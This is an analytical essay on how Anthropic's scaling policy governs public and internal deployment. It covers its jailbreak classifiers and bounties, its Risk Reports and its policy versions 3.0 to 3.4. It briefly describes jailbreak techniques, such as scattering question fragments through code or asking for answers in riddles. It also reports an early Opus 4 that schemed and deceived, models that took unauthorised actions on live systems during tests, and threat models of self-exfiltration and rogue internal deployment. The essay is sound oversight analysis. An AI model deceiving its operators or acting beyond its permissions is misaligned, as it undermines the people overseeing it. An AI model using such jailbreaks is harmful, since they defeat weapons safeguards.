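The policy called for safeguards "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" the dangerous ability. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) gives the most detailed account of how the company interpreted this. Anthropic took the phrase to mean that it must identify the most likely ways AI could help people make and use these weapons, and put significant obstacles in the way. It acknowledged that a stricter reading could require it to guard against unlikely routes as well, or to stop every attempt, but rejected that reading because the drawbacks would be out of proportion to the benefits.

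Anthropic focused on attackers without expertise who would need dozens of answers over weeks or months, and who would probably get them with a universal jailbreak found online. The safeguards were therefore not meant to hide single facts, such as the chemical formula of sarin. Anthropic acknowledged that an attacker might get a complete plan in a short session and carry it out without further help from AI. It considered this less likely, but was less confident that its safeguards would protect against it.

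It matched its measures to the policy's seven criteria as follows.

| Criterion | What Anthropic did |
|---|---|
| Threat modelling | Consulted biosecurity experts, and kept the details confidential |
| Defence in depth | Combined refusal training with classifiers, later review of conversations, a bug bounty and a watch on criminal forums |
| Red-teaming | Ran a research study, a public challenge, a bounty before release and tests of its own |
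| Rapid remediation | Prepared to retrain the classifiers on newly found jailbreaks |
| Monitoring | Used slower classifiers, the bounty and outside intelligence firms to look for jailbreaks |
| Trusted users | Vetted organisations that needed exemptions |
| Third-party environments | Applied the same classifiers and exemption rules on partners' platforms |

### The classifiers and the evidence for them

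The classifiers came from research that Anthropic had published in January. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) started with a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden content. For example, they permitted explanations of high-school chemistry and forbade help with purifying restricted chemicals. A language model without refusal training then wrote questions and answers of both kinds. The researchers expanded this set by translating and rewording the examples and adding known jailbreak techniques. They then trained two classifiers on it, one to check users' messages and one to check the model's answers, which could cut off an answer midway.

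Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype of its safeguards and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. The attackers had to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. After an estimated 4,700 hours of work, nobody had answers to all ten with even half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. But the prototype refused far more harmless requests than later versions did. An improved version for chemical weapons stopped more than 95% of a set of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the model alone. It raised refusals on Claude.ai by 0.38 percentage points and the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%.

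Attackers did better in a later public challenge with eight questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic reported that 339 people got past the classifiers on the first question and that four of them did so on all eight. Those four took about 50 hours on average, and each took at least 33.

Anthropic argued that even a successful jailbreak usually makes a model's answers worse. On seven of the challenge's eight questions, the jailbroken answers contained fewer of the expected details than answers from a model without safeguards. This difference probably exaggerates the loss, because attackers moved on as soon as an answer passed. Better support comes from a small experiment in which Anthropic asked 24 people without biology experience to plan how to acquire a virus. The eight who had a model with safeguards and an expert's jailbreak did no better than the eight who had only the internet, while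 the eight who had a model without safeguards did significantly better. Anthropic warned that other jailbreaks might weaken the model less.

The evidence is weaker for the classifiers that Anthropic released with Opus 4. The public challenge was about chemical weapons, whereas the released classifiers at first covered only biological ones. The released classifiers were also smaller than those in the challenge, and Anthropic had tuned them to refuse fewer legitimate requests, so they may have been easier to bypass. In automated tests, they blocked 99.7% of about 10,000 disguised biology questions and 98.3% of a collection of attacks from an earlier bounty, compared with 93.1% of that collection for the older system. People attacking the pre-release versions still found several working jailbreaks, for which Anthropic said it had effective fixes.

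### Finding and repairing jailbreaks

Because Anthropic expected some attacks to succeed, it also tried to find them quickly. It used slower, more powerful classifiers for "offline" monitoring, as it had planned in 2024. The bug bounty paid between $1,500 and $26,000 for a universal jailbreak. Outside firms watched public forums and black markets for jailbreaks and stolen API keys, the codes that let software use a customer's account. Keys belonging to exempt organisations were a particular concern because a thief could use one to avoid the classifiers.

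Anthropic would repair a weakness by having a language model write many variations on the new jailbreak and then retraining the classifier on them. In a test on about 16,000 earlier red-teaming prompts, Anthropic retrained the classifier on variations of the first half, which cut the success rate of attacks in the second half from 11% to 0.53%. Building a new classifier took less than an hour and testing it took another one or two, but getting it to customers could take days. The retrained classifier also blocked 21.5% of harmless questions on a difficult biology test, up from 17.9%.

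Anthropic expected a highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreak to be available for at most one day in every five to ten, or up to about 73 days a year. This is fairly reassuring if an attacker needs weeks of continuous help, but much less so if one successful session is enough.

### Customers, cloud platforms and exemptions

Anthropic did not list the products that the classifiers covered. According to the activation report, the classifiers worked consistently wherever Anthropic and its partners offered Opus 4, with the same exemption rules. Offline monitoring and repairs also extended to partners' platforms, with some technical differences that Anthropic did not describe. Anthropic kept its documentation on these platforms confidential, so outsiders could not check whether the differences made jailbreaks harder to detect there.

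An organisation could get an exemption from the classifiers if they blocked its legitimate work and it had an established relationship with Anthropic. Anthropic checked that the organisation was genuine, had basic security and had followed the usage policy. Anthropic continued to monitor exempt users and could switch the classifiers back on.

The activation report describes the exemptions much more narrowly than the safeguards report does. It refers to "targeted exemptions from certain classifier actions", while the safeguards report describes access to models whose output the classifiers do not restrict. Neither report gives the number of exempt organisations. The policy also required Anthropic to show that its other controls gave equivalent assurance, but Anthropic offered only the weaker argument that vetting, monitoring and security requirements made abuse of an exemption unlikely.

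### Employees, research and training

Anthropic's published report on the deployment safeguards says almost nothing about the company's own staff. It considers seven ways an attacker might get significant help from the model, including various jailbreaks, a dishonest or hacked trusted customer, and theft of the weights, but not an employee asking an internal copy of the model. The deployment rules it reproduces mention company personnel only in the old ASL-2 exception for fine-tuning. The policy's own definition of deployment safeguards was broader and expressly included employees. The public report is redacted, so Anthropic may have covered employees in the internal version.

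Before releasing Opus 4, Anthropic told staff to spend at least an hour exploring near-final versions of it and Sonnet 4, according to the system card. They filed more than 100 formal reports of surprising behaviour. Employees and some outsiders also tried the model for "ordinary use" before the launch. Neither report on the safeguards states whether the classifiers were already running for these people. If they weren't, Anthropic did not necessarily break its policy, which accepted access controls and monitoring for internal use. But Anthropic did not describe those controls either.

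Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, tested an early version of Opus 4 and advised against deploying it "either internally or externally", because it schemed and deceived so often when deception was useful to it. Apollo thus treated internal use as a decision that needed its own justification. Anthropic had seen similar behaviour, which it attributed mainly to the model's readiness to obey harmful instructions from whoever set it up. It later reduced that readiness and believed that the final model behaved roughly like its other released models, but it did not have results from Apollo's tests on the final model. The classifiers would not have helped, because they detect information about weapons, not whether the model is deceiving its operators.

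Some research requires models without the safeguards. The participants in the weapons-planning trial, whom Anthropic recruited through two contractors, used a version of Opus 4 that had none. Sharma and colleagues needed an unguarded model to write the harmful examples used to train the classifiers. To test Opus 4's behaviour, Anthropic built AI "auditors" that played the user in long conversations with the model, working on their own after a researcher gave them a topic. The auditor was usually a model without refusal training, because other models would not readily write the harmful material that the tests required. This work is well justified, but the two reports on the safeguards do not explain who could run such models or what records Anthropic kept.

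The reports also leave out the answers that a model writes during training. According to the system card, Anthropic did run classifiers over the reasoning that Opus 4 produced in training, and found signs of deception in 0.15% of outputs, compared with 0.37% for Sonnet 3.7. This is a little like the monitoring of internal logs that Anthropic had promised in 2023 and later dropped, but its purpose was to learn about the model's character, not to catch misuse.

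### Most use falls outside the subject of the safeguards

Customers will rarely notice the classifiers, even if all their messages pass through them. Anthropic said in the announcement that the new deployment measures were not meant to address problems unrelated to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. At first the classifiers covered only biological weapons, and Anthropic was still considering whether to extend them to any of the others.

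The system card shows that the classifiers had little effect on subjects other than biology. Anthropic sent Opus 4 tens of thousands of plainly harmful requests, on subjects ranging from cyberattacks to hate speech. The model gave harmful answers to 1.57% of them without the ASL-3 safeguards and to 1.24% with them. The safeguards stopped all of the harmful answers about biology.

For those other subjects, Anthropic relied on the ASL-2 measures, chiefly the model's own training to refuse. One known jailbreak fills the prompt with a long, invented conversation in which the model behaves badly. On one test, it worked on Opus 4 about a quarter of the time. Anthropic considered this a concern but not a threat to its ASL-3 commitments, because those depended on safeguards outside the model. That reasoning is correct for biological weapons, but the new classifiers did not cover requests for ransomware.

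For internal use, the classifiers' narrow range of subjects probably matters more than the lack of any mention of employees. Even if Anthropic had run the same classifiers on every internal conversation, they would have been almost irrelevant to an engineer's everyday coding or an agent's experiments.

### Later classifiers and later models

Anthropic's researchers soon found ways around the first generation of classifiers. An attacker could scatter pieces of a harmful question through a computer program and have the model reassemble it. An attacker could also ask for an answer in riddles or code words, which looked innocent to a classifier that saw only the answer. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested a new system that reads each answer together with the question. Anthropic used it to guard Claude Sonnet 4.5.

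In more than 1,700 hours and about 198,000 attempts, attackers found one serious weakness, meaning an attack that got reasonably detailed answers to more than five of eight questions. Nobody found a jailbreak that worked on all eight. The previous generation had shown 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 attempts, a rate that would have produced about four in the new test. The new system is therefore probably better, but the numbers are small. On real customer traffic in December 2025, it flagged only 0.05% of requests.

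It also needed only 3.5% as much computing power as the previous generation. This greatly weakens one practical reason for leaving internal use uncovered. Checking every answer in a large reinforcement learning run would have taken a lot of computing power in early 2025 and now takes fairly little, though researchers who study dangerous subjects would still need exemptions.

Anthropic kept using the ASL-3 safeguards after Opus 4. In August 2025, it judged that Claude Opus 4.1 was not "notably more capable" than Opus 4. The policy therefore required no new tests, and Anthropic had no new finding that would have justified removing the safeguards. Claude Opus 4.6 still had them in February 2026. Before version 3.0, the rule on exemptions did not change, and Anthropic announced no new terms for trusted users on its policy page.

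## Version 3 (2026): separate rules for public and internal deployment

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced the whole policy with Version 3.0. Anthropic now promises to publish regular reports on its models' risks, keep a public list of safety goals, and make recommendations to the whole industry. These commitments replace the Deployment Standard for future, more dangerous models. The policy also now distinguishes "publicly deployed" models from "internally deployed" ones. This distinction mainly affects what Anthropic must report and has little effect on which safeguards it must apply.

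### Why Anthropic dropped the standards for future models

When Anthropic announced version 3.0, it counted the ASL-3 safeguards as a success. The old policy had led it to build better classifiers at a reasonable cost. It was less optimistic about the higher levels. In 2023 it had left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, hoping that governments would help with the hardest safeguards by the time models needed them, but governments had moved slowly. Some of those safeguards might be impossible for one company to put in place. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which called security against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible".

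The thresholds had also been hard to apply. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Anthropic could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 to be easy to meet, but thought this would undermine the spirit of the policy.

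This argument is reasonable for protecting model weights from a hostile state but much weaker for internal use, because a company can log what its own staff and agents do without help from governments or competitors. Anthropic had promised such logs in 2023. Heavy restrictions on internal use might slow its research and let rivals get ahead, but logging should slow it very little.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) has four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one concerns sabotage by AI systems in sensitive positions, and one concerns automated research. For each threshold, Anthropic lists what it plans to do regardless of what its competitors do and what it thinks every leading developer should do. It now uses the term "ASL" only for the safeguards on existing models.

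Anthropic sets what it calls "nonbinding but publicly-declared" safety goals in a Frontier Safety Roadmap and grades its own progress. In February, it had "moderate confidence" that it would meet its jailbreak-finding goal by January 2027. It met the goal nearly three months early, judging by a comparison with bug bounties that it had run between April and September. Anthropic may change the goals, but promises to try not to weaken one simply because it cannot achieve it.

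### What a Risk Report must cover

Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months. In each report, Anthropic describes how its models might cause a catastrophe, what they can do, which safeguards they have and how much risk remains. It must also say whether it believes the benefits justify that risk, and why.

The report must cover every "publicly deployed" model. Under version 3.0, it must cover an "internally deployed" model only if Anthropic determines that the model could pose significant risks "above and beyond" those of its public models. At a minimum, this includes any model that Anthropic is deploying internally for "large-scale, fully autonomous research".

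Version 2.0 left unclear whether an AI agent counted as an internal user. Under version 3.0, an agent's research is plainly internal deployment, even if no employee uses the model directly. But Anthropic did not define "large-scale" or "fully autonomous". If it ran thousands of research agents and one engineer approved their plans each morning, Anthropic could argue that this research was not fully autonomous. It would then have to report on the model only if it found that the model added significant risk.

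Version 3.0 also has rules for the time between Risk Reports. When Anthropic publicly deploys a model that it judges significantly more capable than those in the latest report, it must publish a discussion of how the model changes the report's analysis. For an internal model, it must publish the discussion within 30 days of determining that the model belongs in a Risk Report.

The 30 days start when Anthropic determines that a model poses significant extra risk, and the policy sets no deadline for that determination. If employees started using a model on 1 March and Anthropic made the determination on 1 May, the discussion would be due by 31 May, three months after employees started using the model.

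On its policy page, Anthropic said the new reports cover risk "across all our deployed models". This summary is accurate only if "deployed" means "publicly deployed", since Anthropic may leave many internal models out of the reports.

### Reporting a risk and reducing it

None of these rules requires Anthropic to apply a particular safeguard to an internal model or to test it before employees start using it. If Anthropic finds that the model adds significant risk, it must publish its analysis. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to do about deployment and development. They tell the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust afterwards. Anthropic needs both bodies to approve a report only when its case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that other companies' models already pose.

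The reports constrain Anthropic a little. Once it describes a safeguard in a report, it must either keep to that description or track and report any noteworthy change. It must also make "a strong attempt" to ensure that lasting changes do not significantly increase the risk. If a report described automatic monitoring of employees' coding sessions, Anthropic could still switch it off but would have to disclose this, usually in the next report.

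If Anthropic started using an in-scope internal model between two reports, the next report must also discuss how Anthropic made that decision and whether it still looks reasonable. In 2025, METR had instead asked for tests before widespread internal use.

Anthropic did more than the policy required. In its first Risk Report, from February 2026, it listed automatic monitoring of staff use of Claude Code, its programming tool, and monitoring of proposed changes to its software.

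### The deployment safeguards that remain

Anthropic's firmest remaining promise on deployment concerns chemical and biological weapons. If a model could significantly help people with basic technical training make such weapons, Anthropic "will maintain or improve" its ASL-3 protections, whose details may change as long as they remain at least as robust. If a model could give more advanced help with novel weapons, Anthropic will extend equally strong protections to more kinds of use. Version 3 drops the threshold for radiological and nuclear weapons, which CBRN-3 had included, and still has none for cyberattacks.

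Anthropic did not state whether these protections apply to its own staff. Version 2.0 defined Deployment Standards to include use by employees, but Version 3 dropped that definition. The old rule requiring access controls and monitoring for internal use now appears only in the changelog. For the two weapons thresholds, Anthropic recommends that developers guard against theft of the weights and misuse through "product surfaces". This recommendation does not cover an employee who asks an internal tool for help with a weapon, because that involves neither stolen weights nor a product surface.

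The recommendations address malicious employees only at the threshold for automated research. At that threshold, Anthropic thinks a developer should make a strong argument that even insiders with "maximal levels of access" could not get significant help in causing a catastrophe. The argument must account for internal tools that are less restricted than public products. Anthropic expects developers to need an internal usage policy, with controls or monitoring strong enough to stop anyone, including the chief executive, from getting around the policy.

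To guard against sabotage, Anthropic recommends that the industry use some combination of limiting what AI systems can access, reviewing code, monitoring or restricting the systems' internal use, and gathering evidence about their capabilities and behaviour. These recommendations fit the dangers of internal use better than the seven criteria of the old Deployment Standard did. But Anthropic says it cannot commit to the industry recommendations "unilaterally and unconditionally". To address sabotage, it plans to describe its models, its monitoring and the level of risk in its Risk Reports, though it also expects to meet the industry recommendation.

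Anthropic's plan for automated research is more substantial. It includes an "eyes on everything" goal, under which Anthropic would keep central logs of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for security threats and suspicious behaviour by insiders. Insiders include "AI systems themselves", which version 2.2 had left unclear. The goal partly revives the logging rule of 2023. The new logs are meant to reveal more, but they would cover only "critical" activities and have no minimum storage period, and keeping them is a goal rather than a condition for using a model.

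The recommendations could become binding in one situation, when Anthropic has or will soon have a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it. Anthropic will then require a strong safety argument along the lines of the recommendations. It will delay development and deployment if necessary, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. Separately, if every competitor with such a model has strong safeguards, Anthropic will match or exceed them. It admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether either situation applies.

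For the seven uses, the duty to report and the planned safeguards in version 3.0 are as follows.

| Use | Whether a Risk Report must cover the model | Safeguards Anthropic plans regardless of competitors |
|---|---|---|
| Public products and the API | Always | ASL-3 protections against chemical and biological weapons |
| Everyday use by employees | If the model is also public, or if it adds significant risk | Unclear whether the ASL-3 protections apply |
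| Outputs generated in training and research | Unclear whether a model in training is internally deployed | Logs of critical AI development, as a goal |
| Safety testing with safeguards reduced | Unclear whether testing is deployment | None specific to testing |
| Access for vetted outsiders | Unclear whether limited access is public deployment | Access controls for users exempt from the classifiers |
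| Service through a cloud partner | Always, if the service is open to the public | ASL-3 protections, and a review of major contracts |
| Autonomous AI research inside the company | Always, if it is large-scale and fully autonomous | Logs of critical AI development, as a goal |

### Changes between versions 3.0 and 3.4

Anthropic amended the policy four times between April and July 2026. The amendments changed which internal models Anthropic must report on, but did not define public or internal deployment. Version 3.4 does define other terms, including "highly capable", "significantly redacted" and "marginal risk analysis".

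| Subject | Version 3.0 (February) | Version 3.1 (April) | Version 3.4 (July) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date for deciding which models to cover | Publication | Publication | A "coverage date" up to 30 days before publication |
| Models with which Anthropic compares an internal model | Its public models | Models in a prior Risk Report | Models in a prior Risk Report |
| Relevant risks of an internal model | All four thresholds | All four thresholds | Misalignment and automated research |
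| Trigger for the 30-day rule | Finding that the internal model belongs in a Risk Report | The same | Finding that its risks significantly exceed those of every model already analysed in public |

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) changed the comparison that decides whether a Risk Report must cover an internal model. Version 3.0 compared the model only with public ones, so a model riskier than all of them had to be in the next report even if an earlier report had covered it. Version 3.1 also compares it with models covered in earlier reports. Anthropic can therefore leave out a model it has already covered, or a second internal model with similar abilities, unless it uses that model for large-scale, fully autonomous research.

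By the time of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), an internal model's ability to help with chemical or biological weapons no longer counted towards whether Anthropic had to report on the model. Perhaps Anthropic reasoned, as it had about theft in 2025, that few people could misuse an internal model. But the change means Anthropic could have an internal model far better at designing pathogens than any public one without having to report on it, unless the model also raised the risk of misalignment or automated research.

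Neither of these changes to the scope for internal models appears in the changelog, but a careful reader can find both in the marked-up comparison that Anthropic publishes with each amendment.

Version 3.2 did not change the categories, but it required Anthropic to brief the Long-Term Benefit Trust regularly on matters including model training and capability tests. Through these briefings, the Trust can learn about a model that nobody outside the company uses. In version 3.3, Anthropic refined its approach to "off-cycle updates", the analyses of individual models that it publishes between Risk Reports, and made "minor terminology changes". These probably included renaming the sabotage threshold from "High-stakes sabotage opportunities" to "Misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings".

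The current rule on off-cycle updates avoids some repetition by counting an analysis in a model's system card as earlier coverage. But it no longer refers to the scope of Risk Reports, and it doesn't mention autonomous research. Anthropic could therefore argue that using an internal model for large-scale, fully autonomous research doesn't trigger the 30-day deadline unless the model's risks also exceed those already analysed. The next full report would still have to cover the model.

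Anthropic also changed the threshold for automated research in version 3.1. Version 3.0 had roughly kept the 2025 measure of two years of progress in one year. The threshold is now met if Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if automation could plausibly have doubled the rate of AI progress. As before, doubling the rate means squaring the normal yearly growth in effective compute.

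In version 3.4, the doubled rate must be measured against both the fastest sustained progress before AI contributed significantly and the progress Anthropic would expect without AI's help. Suppose the best earlier rate was ninefold a year, progress without AI would now have slowed to threefold, and AI agents have brought it back to ninefold. Version 3.1 would count this as doubling, because two years of threefold progress would be achieved in one. Version 3.4 would not, because the rate is no faster than before. A company could therefore depend heavily on research agents without reaching the threshold, which Anthropic explained is meant to mark the start of dramatic self-improvement.

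### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and gave only selected organisations access to it, so the deployment was neither clearly public nor purely internal.

According to Delaney and colleagues, the model had been available inside Anthropic for at least six weeks by then, so internal use must have begun by mid-March at the latest, and possibly before version 3.0 took effect. Version 3.0 required no particular test or review before internal use. The Responsible Scaling Officer had a general duty to approve "relevant" development and deployment decisions, but Anthropic did not state in the policy whether that included giving a model to staff.

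If Anthropic had determined at the start of the six weeks before the announcement that Mythos was an internal model posing significant extra risk, the 30-day rule would have required it to publish a discussion before the announcement. It could have published the discussion afterwards if it made the determination later. Outsiders therefore cannot tell from the dates alone whether Anthropic was late.

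The dispute on LessWrong over the launch partners' early access depends on what "publicly" means:

- If any use outside Anthropic is public deployment, the discussion was due when the launch partners got access.
- If an announcement makes a deployment public, the discussion was due in April.
- If a public model is one that anyone can use, Mythos Preview was not publicly deployed in April at all, and only the rules for internal models could have applied to it.

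The last interpretation fits the ordinary meaning of "public", but it would be strange to treat a model used by dozens of other organisations as internal. In its risk report on Mythos Preview, Anthropic called it its best-aligned model "released to date", so the company evidently regarded limited access as a release. But the policy uses the word "publicly", and a company can release a model to selected customers without making it public.

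In the risk report, Anthropic assesses whether Mythos Preview might act on its own in ways that contribute to serious harm. It considers several routes, such as the model copying itself to an outside computer or setting up a "persistent rogue internal deployment". In that phrase, "deployment" has yet another meaning, which is a model running on the company's systems without permission rather than one Anthropic decided to deploy.

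Anthropic has since rewritten the rule on such discussions, but it did not add a category for limited release or explain when a deployment becomes public.

### Model 2, a model for internal use only

Anthropic published its second Risk Report on 14 August 2026, 30 days after the coverage date of 15 July. The report covered a model that Anthropic called Model 2 and had no plans to release. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), staff used Model 2 and another model, Mythos 5, "heavily" for coding, agentic work and generating data.

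Model 2 seems to have been better at research than the models outsiders could use. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz (2026), the blogger who writes as thezvi, compared scores on a test of how well models could substitute for Anthropic's researchers. Model 2 scored 62.8%, compared with 54.8% for Mythos Preview and 50.3% for Mythos 5. Mowshowitz thought Anthropic might have good reasons to keep such a model to itself. The model might be highly specialised, too dangerous to release, or likely to speed up competitors.

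Anthropic told Axios that it trains and evaluates many exploratory models it does not intend to release, and that Model 2 was one of them. The word "evaluates" understates how Model 2 was used, since staff were using it heavily. The statement implies that there were many other unreleased models. Anthropic had to report only on those it judged to add significant risk.

It is becoming harder to judge whether an internal model is risky enough to report. Anthropic was less confident in its assessment of Model 2 than in earlier assessments, because its most concrete tests no longer detected improvements in the models' abilities. If the tests can't show that one model is more capable than another, they are also a poor guide to whether a model has become risky enough to report.

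Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) shows that the company had gone beyond the policy in managing internal use. By August, it was reviewing models before deploying them internally, monitoring internal use, and using isolated environments and blocking classifiers in some internal deployments. For some kinds of misalignment, Anthropic concluded that external use was less likely than internal use to cause a catastrophe. That is a good reason for the extra precautions, but it also makes the policy look unbalanced, because its firmest safeguards are for public products.

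### Test environments and contractors

Testing can also be dangerous. In July and August 2026, Anthropic and the British government's AI Security Institute disclosed several incidents in which Claude models took unauthorised actions on real computer systems or the live internet during tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explained that the models were running without cyber safeguards so that testers could measure their abilities. In some cases, a mistake in an outside company's test environment gave the models internet access, while in the institute's test they were meant to have it.

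In these tests, the models ran in other organisations' test environments, with fewer safeguards than a customer would encounter. This was neither public deployment nor, in the usual sense, internal use. Version 2.0 listed safety testing among the uses that needed access controls and monitoring, but version 3 has no specific rule for it. Even if Anthropic counted testing as deployment, its remaining ASL-3 protections would not have helped, because they cover chemical and biological weapons.

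In its next Risk Report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing the recent cybersecurity incidents as a reason.

Contractors also do not fit the categories. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the August report disclosed that the classifiers against biological weapons had not covered contractors' conversations, roughly 400,000 a day, from May 2025 to April 2026. The article presented this as more serious than the change in the misalignment rating, which had received most of the attention.

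For most of that period, version 2.2 was in force, and its Deployment Standard covered "our users and customers" and "our employees". Contractors don't clearly fit either group. Access controls and monitoring might have been enough if Anthropic treated contractors like employees, but the missing classifiers would be very hard to justify if it treated them as external users. In version 3, Anthropic mentions contractors together with employees in its recommendation on insiders, but not in its promise to maintain the ASL-3 protections.

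### What happened when Anthropic reached the research threshold

In November 2026, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met the threshold for automated research. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that the company had activated part of its policy.

Under version 2.2, if Anthropic found that a model had reached a research threshold, it would have had to meet a higher Security Standard unless it already did. In version 3.4, reaching the threshold does not require any new safeguard before Anthropic continues using its models internally. Anthropic's plan consists of security research projects, the logging goal, alignment assessments, better red-teaming, and Risk Reports with outside review.

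Anthropic must get an outside review when a significantly redacted Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses the threshold. But Anthropic did not base its November finding on any particular existing model, so it could argue that none was highly capable and that no review was required. That argument would defeat the purpose of the rule, and the Trust could still request a review.

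### Critics and defenders

Most criticism of version 3 on this subject concerns what Anthropic does with models the public never sees. An AI analyst known as ChrisGPT told Axios that if other companies slowed down and Anthropic did not commit to an internal pause, Anthropic would probably be the first to build artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people at most mental work. Techkoll reported that the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, and its chair, Max Tegmark, had criticised Anthropic for racing towards AI that can build itself. Both objections concern work that Anthropic can do without deploying anything publicly, not the policy's definitions.

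Casar (2026), a member of the US Congress, asked Anthropic how often in the past year one of its internally deployed models had acted outside the "container", or closed environment, to which it was supposed to be limited. In a letter of 2 September, he complained that Anthropic's reply had not addressed this question and that the company had not released the logs he wanted. The policy does not require Anthropic to publish such a count, but readers could use it to judge how well the company's controls work without relying on the company's own summary of the risk.

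*Beware delaying public deployment*, an essay about AI companies in general, argues that the most dangerous moment may come before release, which is a reason to worry about rules that are stricter for public models than for internal ones. In the scenario it discusses, an AI inside a company automates research and builds a misaligned successor, which company and government leaders then trust. Safeguards that begin at public release would come too late. A large gap between internal and public models also leaves society less able to understand what is coming. If Anthropic's internal research continues as before, the pause in general releases that the company announced in November could widen this gap.

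The best defence of version 3 is that the Risk Reports contain information that companies usually keep private. Mowshowitz was sceptical of the reports at first but later said he had been wrong. He found some of the August disclosures alarming but credited Anthropic for making them when it did not have to. He was less happy with the coverage date, because a month now seemed like a long time in AI. In October, Mowshowitz (2026) described the company's safety culture in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* as relatively strong but still inadequate.

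He is right that the reports are valuable. Outsiders learned about Model 2 and the contractors' conversations from them. But the classifiers had been missing from those conversations for about 11 months, and a report published every three to six months can reveal such a gap only after people have used the model without protection.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive proposed going further (Amodei, 2026). He argued that a complete pause in AI development would be infeasible and undesirable, but that companies need to slow down enough to manage the risks. He called for laws on risk assessment, testing and auditing, for speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement (AI improving itself without people), and for "embedded evaluators", outside experts with employee-like access.

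Anthropic has voluntarily started working with embedded evaluators. They could help with internal deployment more than another definition of deployment would, because they might see how staff and agents use a model before Anthropic decides whether to report on it. Version 3.4 has no rule about them, so it does not specify which internal systems they may examine or what happens if they object to a model's use.
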